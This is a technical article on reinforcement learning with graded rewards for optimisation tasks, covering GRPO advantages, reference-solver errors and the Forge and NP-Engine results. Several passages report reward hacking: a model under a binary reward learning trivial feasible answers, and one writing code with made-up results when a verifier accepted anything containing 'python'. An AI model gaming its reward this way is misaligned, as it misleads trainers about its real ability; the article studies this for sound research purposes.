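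P(all equal) = p₁^G + p₂^G + p₃^G + …

With two levels this is Bay and Yearick's formula for silent groups. Lin and colleagues express the general version through a quantity they call *feedback resolution*:

resolution = −log(p₁^G + p₂^G + …) / (G − 1)

The resolution is a Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly the answers spread over the levels. The chance of a tie is exp(−(G − 1) × resolution), so it falls exponentially as the resolution rises.

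For a model that passes a feasibility check 90% of the time, all 16 answers in a group pass with probability 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%. The chance that all 16 fail is negligible. How much a graded reward improves on this depends on how the feasible answers differ:

| Model's answers (groups of 16) | Chance of a tie, binary | Chance of a tie, graded |
|---|---|---|
| 90% feasible, in equal parts at three quality levels | 18.5% | 1 in 77 million |
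| 90% feasible: 80% at one level, 10% at another | 18.5% | 2.8% |
| 99% feasible: 90% at one level, 9% at another | 85% | 18.5% |

Whether all sixteen answers to a problem get the same reward, and so give no training signal, depends largely on how often the model gets its most common score. Tours of 50 cities rarely have exactly the same length, so ties should be uncommon unless the model keeps giving the same tour. Cliques of at most eight vertices can get only a few different scores, and a model that usually finds one of size six will often produce sixteen equal rewards. In such tasks, a graded reward delays this problem but doesn't prevent it, and a model that always found the optimum would again get no signal.

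The formula treats ratios as the same level only if they are exactly equal. Ratios of 0.900 and 0.901 count as different levels, so a group can have high resolution even if all its differences are trivial. Lin and colleagues caution that resolution alone doesn't make a reward reliable.

The best-known way to handle silent groups is *dynamic sampling*, from *DAPO* (2025), a training system by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It draws answers to more problems than the batch needs, discards problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. When *DAPO* added this step to four earlier changes, its model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%.

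Generating the discarded answers takes computing time. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling learned fastest but had to draw 3.5 times as many answers. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training down, because a few very long responses often determine how long a batch takes. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues against this filtering because very hard and very easy problems are the most likely to produce uniform groups, so the filter concentrates training on a narrow range of medium difficulty. It proposes drawing more answers for hard problems instead.

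The filter has to be redefined for graded rewards. If "right" means feasible, it discards the group with rewards of 60 to 90, though graded rewards are meant to use such groups. Zeng and colleagues keep the group by discarding a problem only if all its rewards are identical. They also track the share of problems that survive the filter. When they trained on sorting or multiplication at a fixed, easy difficulty, the share eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. Making the problems harder as the model improved kept the share high.

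Another proposal adds artificial failures to all-correct groups so that they still provide a training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates that adding one zero reward to a group of sixteen correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage of about 0.24. This would help little with routes, because every feasible tour would get the same advantage.

### Where training would settle under the drift penalty

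The advantages describe a single update. To see where the updates lead, consider the objective that training with a drift penalty is meant to maximise. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to a problem, π(y) the probability after training, and β the weight of the penalty. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

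The probabilities must add up to 1, a constraint that a Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

R(y) − β [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y), as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in an appendix, gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, note. But it cancels when we compare two answers a and b:

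π(a) / π(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

If a binary reward marks both answers as feasible, R(a) − R(b) is zero and the last factor is 1, so the odds between them don't change, whatever the value of β. A starting model that gives the 76-block van route ten times as often as the 32-block one would still do so after perfect training, even if it no longer gave any infeasible routes.

A graded reward changes the odds. The two routes have quality ratios of 0.39 and 0.94, so with β = 0.1 the factor is exp(5.4), about 230, and the short route ends up 23 times as likely as the long one. *Forge* uses β = 0.001, which makes the factor enormous even for small differences:

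| Difference in reward | Change in odds, β = 0.1 | Change in odds, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | × 1.01 | × 2.7 |
| 0.01 | × 1.1 | × 22,000 |
| 0.1 | × 2.7 | × 3 × 10⁴³ |

At β = 0.1, a model at the optimum would still give many answers 10% worse than its best. At β = 0.001, nearly all the probability would go to the best answers the starting model could give, so the plain ratio, its fifth power and almost any other reward that rises with quality would have nearly the same optimum. A binary reward is the exception, because answers with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other at any β.

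Vojnovic and Yun identify two ways in which GRPO departs from this objective. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward relative to the penalty, so the penalty counts for less as the answers' rewards become more alike. *DeepSeekMath*'s formula for estimating the KL divergence also acts in training like the divergence measured in the opposite direction. Dropping the division and using the KL divergence directly restores the exponential form. In GRPO's own solution, the factor that multiplies an answer's starting probability still rises with its expected advantage, so two answers with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other. Vojnovic and Yun suggest that even at β = 0.04 the reward may largely determine the outcome.

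The *DAPO* team and the developers of Dr. GRPO also leave the penalty out. Dr. GRPO's developers argue that the penalty is meant to keep the model where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based grader doesn't have this limitation. However, a weak penalty has a drawback for systems that draw several answers and keep the best, because the answers need to vary. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that when the penalty is weak and rewards are equal, the optimum itself tends to concentrate on few answers.

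### Why the shape of the reward still matters

Nearly every graded reward has the same optimum at β = 0.001, but the choice between them still matters because training doesn't get near that optimum. Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems in batches of 16, or about 940 batches, and afterward their model's feasible answers had an average quality ratio of only about 0.5. The derivation also assumes that the model can give any answer any probability. A real network may be unable to, because it has to produce good tours for thousands of different maps with one set of parameters.

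When a run stops early, the result depends on how fast each preference grows. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that under idealised learning, the logarithm of the odds between two outcomes changes linearly with training time. In the simplest case, where each answer's probability can move freely and there is no drift penalty, training for a time t changes the odds between two answers by a factor of exp(t × difference in reward). This is the formula for the optimum under a drift penalty of strength β, with 1/β replaced by t. A short run therefore ends up where a long run with a strong penalty would settle, and the size of each reward difference affects the odds there.

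Raising the ratio to the fifth power makes the preference for a solution scoring 0.9 over one scoring 0.8 grow 2.6 times as fast as it does with the plain ratio, while the preference for 0.6 over 0.5 grows only about half as fast. Dividing by the standard deviation scales these rates by a different factor in each group, but keeps their proportions within a group.

The idealised version leaves out sampling. A real update can directly reinforce only answers that the model gave. If the starting model finds the best tour once in a million attempts, that tour will probably never appear in a group of 16, however large a factor the formula for the optimum assigns to it. The model has to reach it through intermediate answers. Reinforcing tours with a ratio of 0.6 over those with 0.5 may teach it habits, such as visiting neighbouring stops together, that make a ratio of 0.7 more likely in the next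 batch. A feasibility check rewards none of these steps, and raising the ratio to the tenth power gives almost no reward for the early ones.

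## The reference solver and what its errors do to learning

The quality ratio is only as accurate as the reference value in it. If the reference solver returns a tour 24% longer than the shortest one, every answer to that problem scores 24% too high. Whether this changes what the model learns depends on how the trainer uses the ratio.

### Where reference values come from

An exact solver that runs to completion returns the optimum and a proof that nothing better exists. This is often practical even for NP-hard problems, because many training problems are small. The clique problems in the *Forge* benchmark have at most 20 vertices, so each has at most about a million subsets, which a program can check in seconds. On larger problems the solver may have to stop early and return the best solution it has found, which may be no better than a heuristic's. Jiang and colleagues report that their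 trained 7-billion-parameter model did better on routing problems than Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, when both had the same amount of time.

Jiang and colleagues use strong heuristics for some of their problems. For the travelling salesman problem, they use the Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun solver (LKH), which improves a tour by exchanging several legs at once. The optimality gaps they report for tours are therefore measured against LKH's results rather than the true optimum. This makes little difference at their problem sizes, since LKH almost always finds the optimum for 100 cities or fewer.

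*Forge* improves its nearest-stop tours with a simpler method, *2-opt*, which removes two legs, reverses the stretch between them and keeps the result if it is shorter. Removing A-C and B-D from the 32-block van route A-C-B-D-E-F-A and reversing the stretch between them gives the 30-block optimum, A-B-C-D-E-F-A. The search can stop at a tour that only a larger rearrangement would shorten. Because the search has a time limit, the reference value can depend on the computer's speed.

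For well-known test problems, researchers keep records of the best solution anyone has found. Jiang and colleagues use these records for job-shop scheduling, where each job passes through a set of machines in its own order and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the record finishing time averages 1,228.9 and their model's averages 1,403.6, a ratio of about 0.88. Records cover only a fixed collection of problems, so they suit testing better than training, which needs thousands of new problems.

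All these values come from actual solutions, which can't be better than the optimum, so any error makes the ratio too high. A provable bound errs in the other direction. Li and colleagues illustrate the knapsack task with a capacity of 20 and four items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 1.38 |

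If items could be split, the best packing would take them in order of value per unit of weight. Items 2, 3 and 0 fit whole, and half of item 1 fills the remaining space, for a total of 27.5. Packing only whole items can't beat this total, and their values are whole numbers, so 27 is an upper bound. The best packing is items 1, 2 and 3, which weigh 19 and are worth 26, but Li and colleagues give items 0, 2 and 3, worth 25, as the optimal solution. The best packing would therefore score 26/25 = 1.04 against the paper's solution and 26/27 = 0.96 against the bound.

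### Solutions planted by the generator

A program that generates problems can also choose a solution first and build the problem around it. For the clique task, the *Forge* generator picks some vertices, links them all to each other, and adds more vertices and random edges. Li and colleagues state that this makes the planted clique the largest in the graph, but the random edges can extend it.

Suppose the generator plants a clique of 4 in a graph of 20 vertices and then links every other pair with probability 1/2. A given outside vertex has edges to all four planted ones with probability 1/16. There are 16 outside vertices, so the chance that at least one of them extends the clique to five is

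1 − (15/16)¹⁶ = 64%

Larger cliques can also form elsewhere in the graph. The risk is lower when the planted clique is larger, and the same calculation gives 5% for a planted clique of 8. For independent sets, the risk is highest in sparse graphs, because an outside vertex extends the set if it has no edge to any member.

For graph colouring, the generator divides the vertices into colour classes and adds edges only between different classes. The planted colouring is therefore always valid, but it may use more colours than necessary. For example, colouring a ring of six vertices red, green, blue, red, green, blue is valid, but two alternating colours would be enough. The generator could guarantee optimality by picking one vertex from each class and linking all of these vertices to one another. They would then all need different colours, so no valid colouring could use fewer colours than there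 are classes.

### How much the choice of solver moves the score

Jiang and colleagues measured several heuristics on 100 maps with 40 to 60 cities. The last column below shows how a tour 10% longer than the optimum would score if each method produced the reference value, using its average gap:

| Reference | Average gap | Score of the same tour |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 24.1% | 1.13 |
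| Ant colony optimisation | 18.0% | 1.07 |
| Farthest insertion | 4.4% | 0.95 |
| OR-Tools | 2.6% | 0.93 |
| Optimum | 0% | 0.91 |

Nearest neighbour always goes next to the closest unvisited city. Farthest insertion starts with a small loop and repeatedly adds the city farthest from the loop, inserting it where it adds the least length. Ant colony optimisation generates many tours at random and gradually favours legs that appear in short tours. OR-Tools is Google's optimisation software.

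OR-Tools' error varied from map to map. Its tour was within 1% of the LKH tour's length on 28% of the maps, within 5% on 86% and within 10% on 99%. These figures apply only to cities with positions on a map. *Forge* draws the distance between each pair of cities at random, and a heuristic's error can be quite different on such problems.

### When the error cancels out

In a group where every answer is feasible, standard GRPO removes the reference value completely. Let mᵢ be the objective value of answer i in a maximisation problem, h the reference value, and μ and σ the average and standard deviation of the objective values in the group. Each reward is mᵢ/h, possibly with a constant for correct format, which also cancels. The advantage is then

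Aᵢ = (mᵢ/h − μ/h) / (σ/h) = (mᵢ − μ) / σ

For minimisation, the reward is h/mᵢ, and h again cancels from the numerator and denominator, even if the trainer raises the ratio to a power. In these groups, any positive reference value, however wrong, therefore produces the same update as the optimum, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that many implementations add to σ.

The reference does matter in a group that also contains infeasible answers, because it determines how large the quality differences are compared with the fixed penalty. The group with packings worth 60, 80 and 90 and one infeasible answer gets these advantages under the *Forge* formula:

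| Reference value | Worth 60 | Worth 80 | Worth 90 | Infeasible | Spread among feasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.77 | −1.71 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.71 | −1.72 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.66 | −1.73 | 0.18 |

If the optimum is 100, a poor heuristic could give a reference value of 50, and a loose bound could give 200. The poor heuristic's value increases the influence of quality on the update, and the loose bound reduces it. Neither changes the ranking of the answers.

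A wrong reference has the same effect as changing the penalty. With a reference of 50, the ratios are twice as large as they should be, and the feasibility terms are 1.2, 1.6, 1.8 and −1.5. Halving all four leaves the advantages unchanged and gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and −0.75, the same terms as the correct reference with a penalty of 0.75. Likewise, a reference of 200 has the same effect as a penalty of 3.

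For tours of 40 to 60 cities, using OR-Tools as the reference instead of the optimum is like lowering the penalty from 1.5 to 1.46, and using nearest neighbour is like lowering it to 1.21. The right penalty is uncertain by far more than that, so even a crude heuristic is probably good enough for this purpose. But raising the ratio to a power magnifies the error. At the fifth power, the nearest-neighbour reference makes the quality term 2.9 times too large, which is like lowering the penalty to 0.51.

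The cancellation also requires all answers in a group to share one reference value. If the trainer reran a randomised or time-limited heuristic for each answer, a packing worth 89 might be scored against a reference of 98 and get 0.908, while one worth 90 was scored against 100 and got 0.900. The worse packing would then get the higher advantage. Computing the reference value once and storing it with the problem avoids this.

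### Where the error still matters

A pass threshold compares the ratio with a fixed number, so the reference value doesn't cancel. With a threshold of 0.9 and the optimum as the reference, a tour passes if it is at most 11% longer than the optimum. The limit rises to 14% with OR-Tools as the reference and to 38% with nearest neighbour.

Filters for training data have the same weakness. Li and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5 for worked solutions should limit tours to twice the optimal length, but with a nearest-neighbour reference it would allow tours up to 2.5 times the optimal length.

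Reference errors can also distort the order in which the model sees problems. In *NP-Engine*, Li and colleagues defined difficulty levels partly by the quality of the solutions that models reached, so a weak reference would make a problem look easier than it is. Zeng and colleagues make problems harder once 90% of answers pass. With a weak reference, this rule would raise the difficulty too early.

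If the advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation, it is (mᵢ − μ)/h for maximisation, so a reference half the correct size doubles the problem's influence on the update. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch doesn't fix this, since all problems in the batch share that number. In both cases, the model learns most from the problems with the weakest references.

A heuristic reference can also distort comparisons between problems, especially if it gets worse as problems grow. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the average gap of ant colony optimisation was 2.0% for 10 to 30 cities, 18.0% for 40 to 60, and 36.7% for 70 to 100. Against that reference, a model whose tours were always 10% longer than the optimum would score 0.93, 1.07 and 1.24 on the small, medium and large maps. It would seem to improve with size even though its tours were equally good throughout.

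### When the model beats its reference

*NP-Engine* describes its heuristic solutions as an upper bound for evaluating language models, but the *Forge* benchmark results contradict both this description and the stated maximum ratio of 1. On the meeting-scheduling task, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave feasible answers to 97.0% of the problems and had an average quality ratio of 97.5%. Infeasible answers count as 0, so the average could not exceed 97.0% if every ratio were at most 1. Unless the reported figures contain an error, the model beat the reference on at least one problem and the benchmark did not cap the score.

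Stronger models would regularly beat a weak reference. On maps with 40 to 60 cities, Jiang and colleagues' model has an average gap of 0.70% when it keeps the best of eight tours, compared with 2.59% for OR-Tools. The model would therefore average about 1.02 against an OR-Tools reference.

A trainer might cap the ratio at 1 to keep rewards within the stated range. Suppose the shortest possible tour has length 100, the reference solver found one of length 124, and the model gives tours of length 105, 110, 115 and 120. With the cap, all four get a reward of 1, so the group provides no training signal. Without the cap, the rewards run from 1.03 to 1.18 and the advantages are the same as with the true optimum. The cap therefore lets the reference solver's error affect training when it would otherwise have cancelled. If the reference were optimal, the cap would never take effect.

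Leaving the ratio uncapped also has a drawback, because weak references then raise scores. A benchmark's average goes up if its developers choose a worse solver. If training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a problem on which the solver timed out with a very poor solution could dominate a batch. A model that can influence its own reference, for instance by posing the problems itself, could also exploit the uncapped ratio.

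It is safer to set the cap using a provable bound. In the knapsack example, the reference solution is worth 25 and no packing can be worth more than 27, so the trainer can cap the ratio at 27/25 = 1.08 without affecting any legitimate answer. A higher ratio could only come from a faulty grader.

### What experiments with faulty verifiers add

Most research on imperfect rewards in RLVR deals with binary graders, or *verifiers*. A verifier makes a *false positive* when it accepts a wrong answer and a *false negative* when it rejects a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

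The simplest case is random error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse it with a quantity called *Youden's index*:

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

A verifier that accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.5. On average, a right answer earns 0.5 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more under a perfect verifier. Subtracting the group average removes the 0.2 that wrong answers earn. In Rad and colleagues' theory, a model with a positive J eventually learns as much as it would from a perfect verifier, only more slowly. With J = 0 it learns nothing, and with a negative J it gets worse. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly corrupting the rewards, and accuracy began to fall during training when J dropped below zero.

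In real training runs, which are finite, random errors can lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiments, models trained at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the gap. It added random errors to the rewards of two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems and varied the number of answers per problem. The gap persisted even with many more answers.

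Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping those of 10% of individual answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7.

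Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. With an error-free verifier, training raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Random errors mainly delayed learning. When the verifier also accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, it was accepting nearly everything the model produced by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off well below 90%. When it instead accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

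Egashira and colleagues also cut the tolerance range in half, covering only answers above the true value or only answers below it. The verifier then made fewer errors at the start of training, but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to guess too high or too low. In optimisation, a tolerance for long tours is always one-sided, since no tour is shorter than the optimum. But the finding doesn't transfer directly, because a longer tour is no more likely to pass than a shorter one.

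Test suites for programming tasks are a closer parallel to a fixed reference value. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) points out that the errors in these suites are tied to particular tasks and recur, so a suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the leaky tests in Zhang's study raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2.

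Wrong answer keys are also fixed errors, and they appear to be more harmful. Earlier work found that training on supposedly 100% wrong answers lowered performance by only about 5%. Bridgewater (2026), the investment firm, summarises a study that attributed the small drop to correct answers mixed in with the wrong ones. Training on answers properly checked to be wrong lowered performance by over 9%.

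### What carries over to graded rewards

The errors in these experiments can all give a wrong answer a score at least as high as a right one. A wrong reference value in an uncapped ratio can't do that, because it multiplies the scores of all feasible answers to a problem by the same factor. This kind of error is therefore probably less harmful than the results on noisy verifiers suggest. Those results apply more directly to mistakes in the feasibility check and to pass thresholds.

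When the reward uses a threshold, a weak reference can halt learning, as Youden's index (J) shows. Suppose the trainer wants tours within 11% of the optimum and sets the threshold at 0.9, but with a nearest-neighbour reference, tours up to 38% longer than the optimum pass. Early in training, 20% of the model's tours are within 11%, 50% pass only because the reference is weak, and 30% fail. The verifier accepts every good tour but also 50 of every 80 bad ones, so J = 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. Once all the tours are within 38%, the verifier accepts every bad tour too, and J falls to 0. The model then gets no further signal, even if most of its tours are still well over 11% longer than the optimum. Egashira and colleagues' tolerance experiment stalled in the same way. A cap at 1 has a similar effect once all the model's answers are at least as good as the reference.

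Corrections for random errors are unlikely to help here. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often the verifier flips a reward and adjusts the update accordingly. But the error in a stored reference value is the same for every answer to the problem and, when the reference comes from a heuristic, always makes the ratio too high.

The method in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) looks more useful. It combines a strict mathematics checker with a learned reward model that gives graded scores. In their tests, the best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68% of right ones. The reward model, at its most lenient setting, accepted 92% of right answers but also 46% of wrong ones. They therefore used the checker to divide answers into two classes and the reward model only to rank answers within each class. They rescaled the reward model's scores to a band around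 1 for answers the checker accepted and a band around 0 for those it rejected. On problems whose answers are hard to check, a model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for one trained with the checker alone and 54.6 for one trained with the reward model alone.

In an optimisation task, the feasibility check could replace the checker and the objective value could replace the reward model. With a band from 0.9 to 1.1, packings worth 60, 80 and 90 would get 0.90, 1.03 and 1.10. These rewards don't depend on the reference value h, which cancels out of the rescaling (mᵢ − lowest) / (highest − lowest) even when the group contains infeasible answers. But feasible packings worth 90.0 and 90.1 would also get 0.90 and 1.10 if they were the lowest and highest in their group.

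### Checking the reference

The first check is to run each reference solution through the program that grades the model. The scheduling example in *Forge* would fail this check because it gives one attendee a half-hour meeting at 10:00 and a second meeting at 10:20. Moving the second meeting to 10:30 fixes the clash without changing the score, but in other cases an illegal reference could score better than any legal answer and make every ratio too low.

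A bound on the optimum shows how wrong a reference could be, even when the optimum is unknown. In the knapsack example, the optimum is at most 27, so the reference of 25 is at most 7.4% below it. Bounds that are quick to compute can be loose, though. A tour with one leg removed still connects all the stops, so no tour can be shorter than the shortest network that connects them. For the van, this network is 21 blocks long, well below the optimum of 30.

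A second solver can narrow the range from the other side, since the trainer can keep the better of two feasible solutions. It doesn't have to run on every problem. uw-nsl's *TinyV*, a grading system for mathematics, adds a small language model to catch right answers that the rule-based checker rejects, which takes 6% more computation. A trainer of optimisation tasks could similarly reserve a slow, strong solver for problems where the reference and the bound are far apart.

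Ratios above 1 are worth auditing because each one reveals an error in either the reference or the grader. The set-cover example in *Forge* asks for the fewest sets that cover six elements, and Li and colleagues give three as the minimum. Two of the listed sets, {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, already cover all six, so a model that chose them would score 1.5. If an independent check confirms that such an answer is feasible, its value should replace the stored reference before the next round of training. This audit finds only the references that the model has beaten, so a weak model will expose few faulty references.

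Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted score alongside the training reward. For an optimisation task, the trusted score could be the optimality gap on a few hundred problems that an exact solver has solved to optimality. If the gap keeps shrinking while a capped reward stays flat, the model's solutions have become better than the reference solver's.

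## What models learned from quality-graded rewards

After training with the graded reward, a small language model gave feasible answers to more than three times as many optimisation problems as before. Li and colleagues reported this in *NP-Engine* (October 2025) and again, with further experiments, in *Forge* (Findings of ACL 2026). The quality of the feasible answers improved much less, and the improvement was clear in only one group of tasks.

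### Ten tasks and one small model

The ten tasks fall into five categories. The graph tasks are clique, independent set and colouring, and the selection tasks are subset sum, set cover and knapsack. The planning tasks are the travelling salesman problem and finding the longest cycle in a graph. Scheduling and partition have one task each. The benchmark has 100 new problems per task, mostly larger than the training problems. For example, its travelling salesman problems have 45 to 55 cities, while the hardest ones in training have 35 to 45.

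Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and limited its responses to 4,096 tokens. *Forge* describes three rounds of training with 5,000 new problems each, while *NP-Engine* describes three passes through 5,000 examples. The two papers report identical scores in every category, so they presumably describe the same model, but it's unclear whether it was trained on 15,000 different problems or 5,000.

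The last column below, which is not in either paper, again divides the average quality ratio by the success rate.

| Model | Success rate | Average quality ratio | Quality among feasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 29.6% | 14.6% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 93.1% | 46.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 36.2% | 58% |
| OpenAI o3 | 91.5% | 76.9% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 88.8% | 79.9% | 90% |

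The abstract of *Forge* gives GPT-4o a success rate of 29.6% and a quality ratio of 14.6%, but those figures belong to the untrained Qwen model. The figures shown here come from the paper's results table. The trained model still beats GPT-4o on both measures, but it leads by 10 points in average quality ratio, not the 32 implied by the abstract, and GPT-4o's feasible answers were better on average. All three comparison models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rankings are now mainly of historical interest.

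### More feasible answers of similar quality

The average quality ratio can rise because more answers are feasible or because the feasible ones are better. Here the success rate grew by a factor of 3.15 and the average quality ratio by a factor of 3.19, so nearly all of the gain came from feasibility. The categories differ, though:

| Category | Success before | Success after | Quality before | Quality after |
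|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 11.0% | 89.7% | 28% | 31% |
| Scheduling | 40.0% | 85.0% | 50% | 51% |
| Partition | 67.0% | 99.0% | 51% | 54% |
| Selection | 26.7% | 93.7% | 57% | 84% |
| Planning | 3.5% | 98.2% | 29% | 29% |

Quality among feasible answers rose at least slightly in every category. The overall figure doesn't show this because the trained model gives many more feasible answers to graph and planning problems, where its quality ratios are low. With all categories weighted equally, the average rose from 43% to 50%. Selection accounts for about three-quarters of that increase.

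Even the gain in selection may not require much optimisation. In the benchmark's knapsack problems, every item is worth between 1.2 and 1.6 per unit of weight, so any packing that uses the full capacity is worth at least 75% (1.2/1.6) of the best one. A model could improve a great deal just by adding items until nothing more fits, without comparing them.

In the graph category, the trained model's 31% is not far above what trivial answers score. Giving every vertex its own colour scores about 0.19 on a typical benchmark graph. Submitting two linked vertices as a clique scores about 0.33, and submitting two unlinked vertices as an independent set scores about 0.11. These three scores average roughly 0.2. In the partition task, almost any balanced split probably scores about 0.5.

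All these before-and-after comparisons call for caution because the two models solved different problems. The untrained model found feasible answers to only 3.5% of the planning problems (7 of 200), and those were probably among the easier ones. If the trained model reached the same average on a harder set, it may have improved on the problems that both could solve. Li and colleagues don't compare the models on those shared problems, which would show whether it did.

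Still, the pattern fits the earlier calculation that feasibility largely determines the advantages as long as infeasible answers are common. This model's training may have ended before quality became the main signal.

### Training with other rewards

To find out what the grading contributed, Li and colleagues trained the same model with two simpler rewards. The first was binary and gave every feasible answer a 1. They label the second as lacking the "ground truth", meaning the reference value.

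| Reward | Success rate | Average quality ratio | Quality among feasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 86.6% | 17.8% | 21% |
| No reference value | 76.2% | 25.6% | 34% |
| Graded | 93.1% | 46.6% | 50% |

The abstract's claim that graded rewards improve solutions by 28.8% over binary ones refers to a difference in percentage points, between 46.6 and 17.8. Most of this difference comes from better feasible answers, since the success rates are fairly close. The graded reward's improvement over the untrained model came mostly from producing more feasible answers.

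The two comparisons are consistent if training for feasibility alone makes answers worse. Quality among feasible answers fell from 49% before training to 21% after training with the binary reward. Part of this drop could come from a changed mix of tasks, as the model started to solve more graph and planning problems. But if the model had kept its original quality in each category and reached the success rates of the graded run, the figure would have been about 43%, so the rest of the drop must have another cause.

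The decline looks even steeper without the partition task. If the binary run balanced nearly all its splits, as the graded run did, partition would account for about 10 of its 17.8 points. Feasible answers in the other four categories would then have an average ratio of about 12%, which suggests trivial answers such as giving every vertex its own colour.

The earlier result that a binary reward leaves the odds between two feasible answers unchanged applies only to answers to the same problem. A language model also learns habits that carry over from problem to problem. Giving a trivial answer earns the full reward every time, while attempting a better one sometimes fails. Training therefore favours the habit of giving trivial answers, even though no single update raises the odds of a trivial answer relative to a better feasible one. *Forge* describes this outcome as reward hacking and observes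 it early in training.

On this reading, the graded reward's main benefit was that the model learned the constraints without defaulting to trivial answers. The evidence supports this reasonably well for the average over all tasks, but is weaker for the graph category, where the model's answers remained close to trivial quality even with grading.

The middle row of the table is hard to interpret. *Forge* calls the reward "coarse" and gives no formula. *NP-Engine* uses the same label for a row in a different experiment, which trained only on the travelling salesman problem, and describes it as a variant without the heuristic's accurate values. That row has a 90.0% success rate and an average quality ratio of 25.6%, the same ratio that *Forge* gives for training on all ten tasks.

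On four of five general benchmarks, the binary run in *Forge* also has exactly the same scores as the run without a reference value in *NP-Engine*. Two separately trained models would rarely agree so closely, so the tables may contain a copying or labelling error. The gap between 21% and 50% is large enough that it could remain after some mistakes were corrected, but repeating the comparison with several runs per reward and a stated formula for each reward would make it more convincing.

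### Tours more than three times too long

In the travelling salesman experiment, which involved only one task, Li and colleagues trained with the graded reward on several mixtures of easy, medium and hard maps. These runs reached success rates of 97% to 100%, compared with 90% without the reference value and 4% before training. Quality among feasible answers was 28% to 29% in every trained run, including the one without the reference value. On this task, the reference value seems to have helped the model produce valid tours more often, but not shorter ones.

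A ratio of 0.29 corresponds to a tour about 3.4 times as long as the heuristic's, which is worse than the delivery route that *Forge* dismisses as useless.

The nearly constant ratio suggests that the model learned to list every city once, in an order that depended little on distance. Since the distances are random, any order chosen without using them would give about the same average ratio in every run. Whether that average would be near 0.29 depends on the range of the distances, which neither paper states. The untrained model's valid tours had an average ratio of 0.48, but there were only four.

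### Imitation gave better answers but fewer feasible ones

Li and colleagues also trained the model by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to reproduce example solutions. The examples were the 10,000 filtered solutions from Qwen3-235B-Thinking mentioned earlier. *Forge* calls them optimal, though the filter was far too loose to ensure this.

The resulting model had a success rate of 56.8% and an average quality ratio of 43.0%. It gave far fewer feasible answers than the model trained by reinforcement learning, but they were much better, with an average ratio of 76%:

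| Category | Quality among feasible answers, imitation | Quality among feasible answers, graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | 84% | 31% |
| Scheduling | 91% | 51% |
| Partition | 52% | 54% |
| Selection | 91% | 84% |
| Planning | 76% | 29% |

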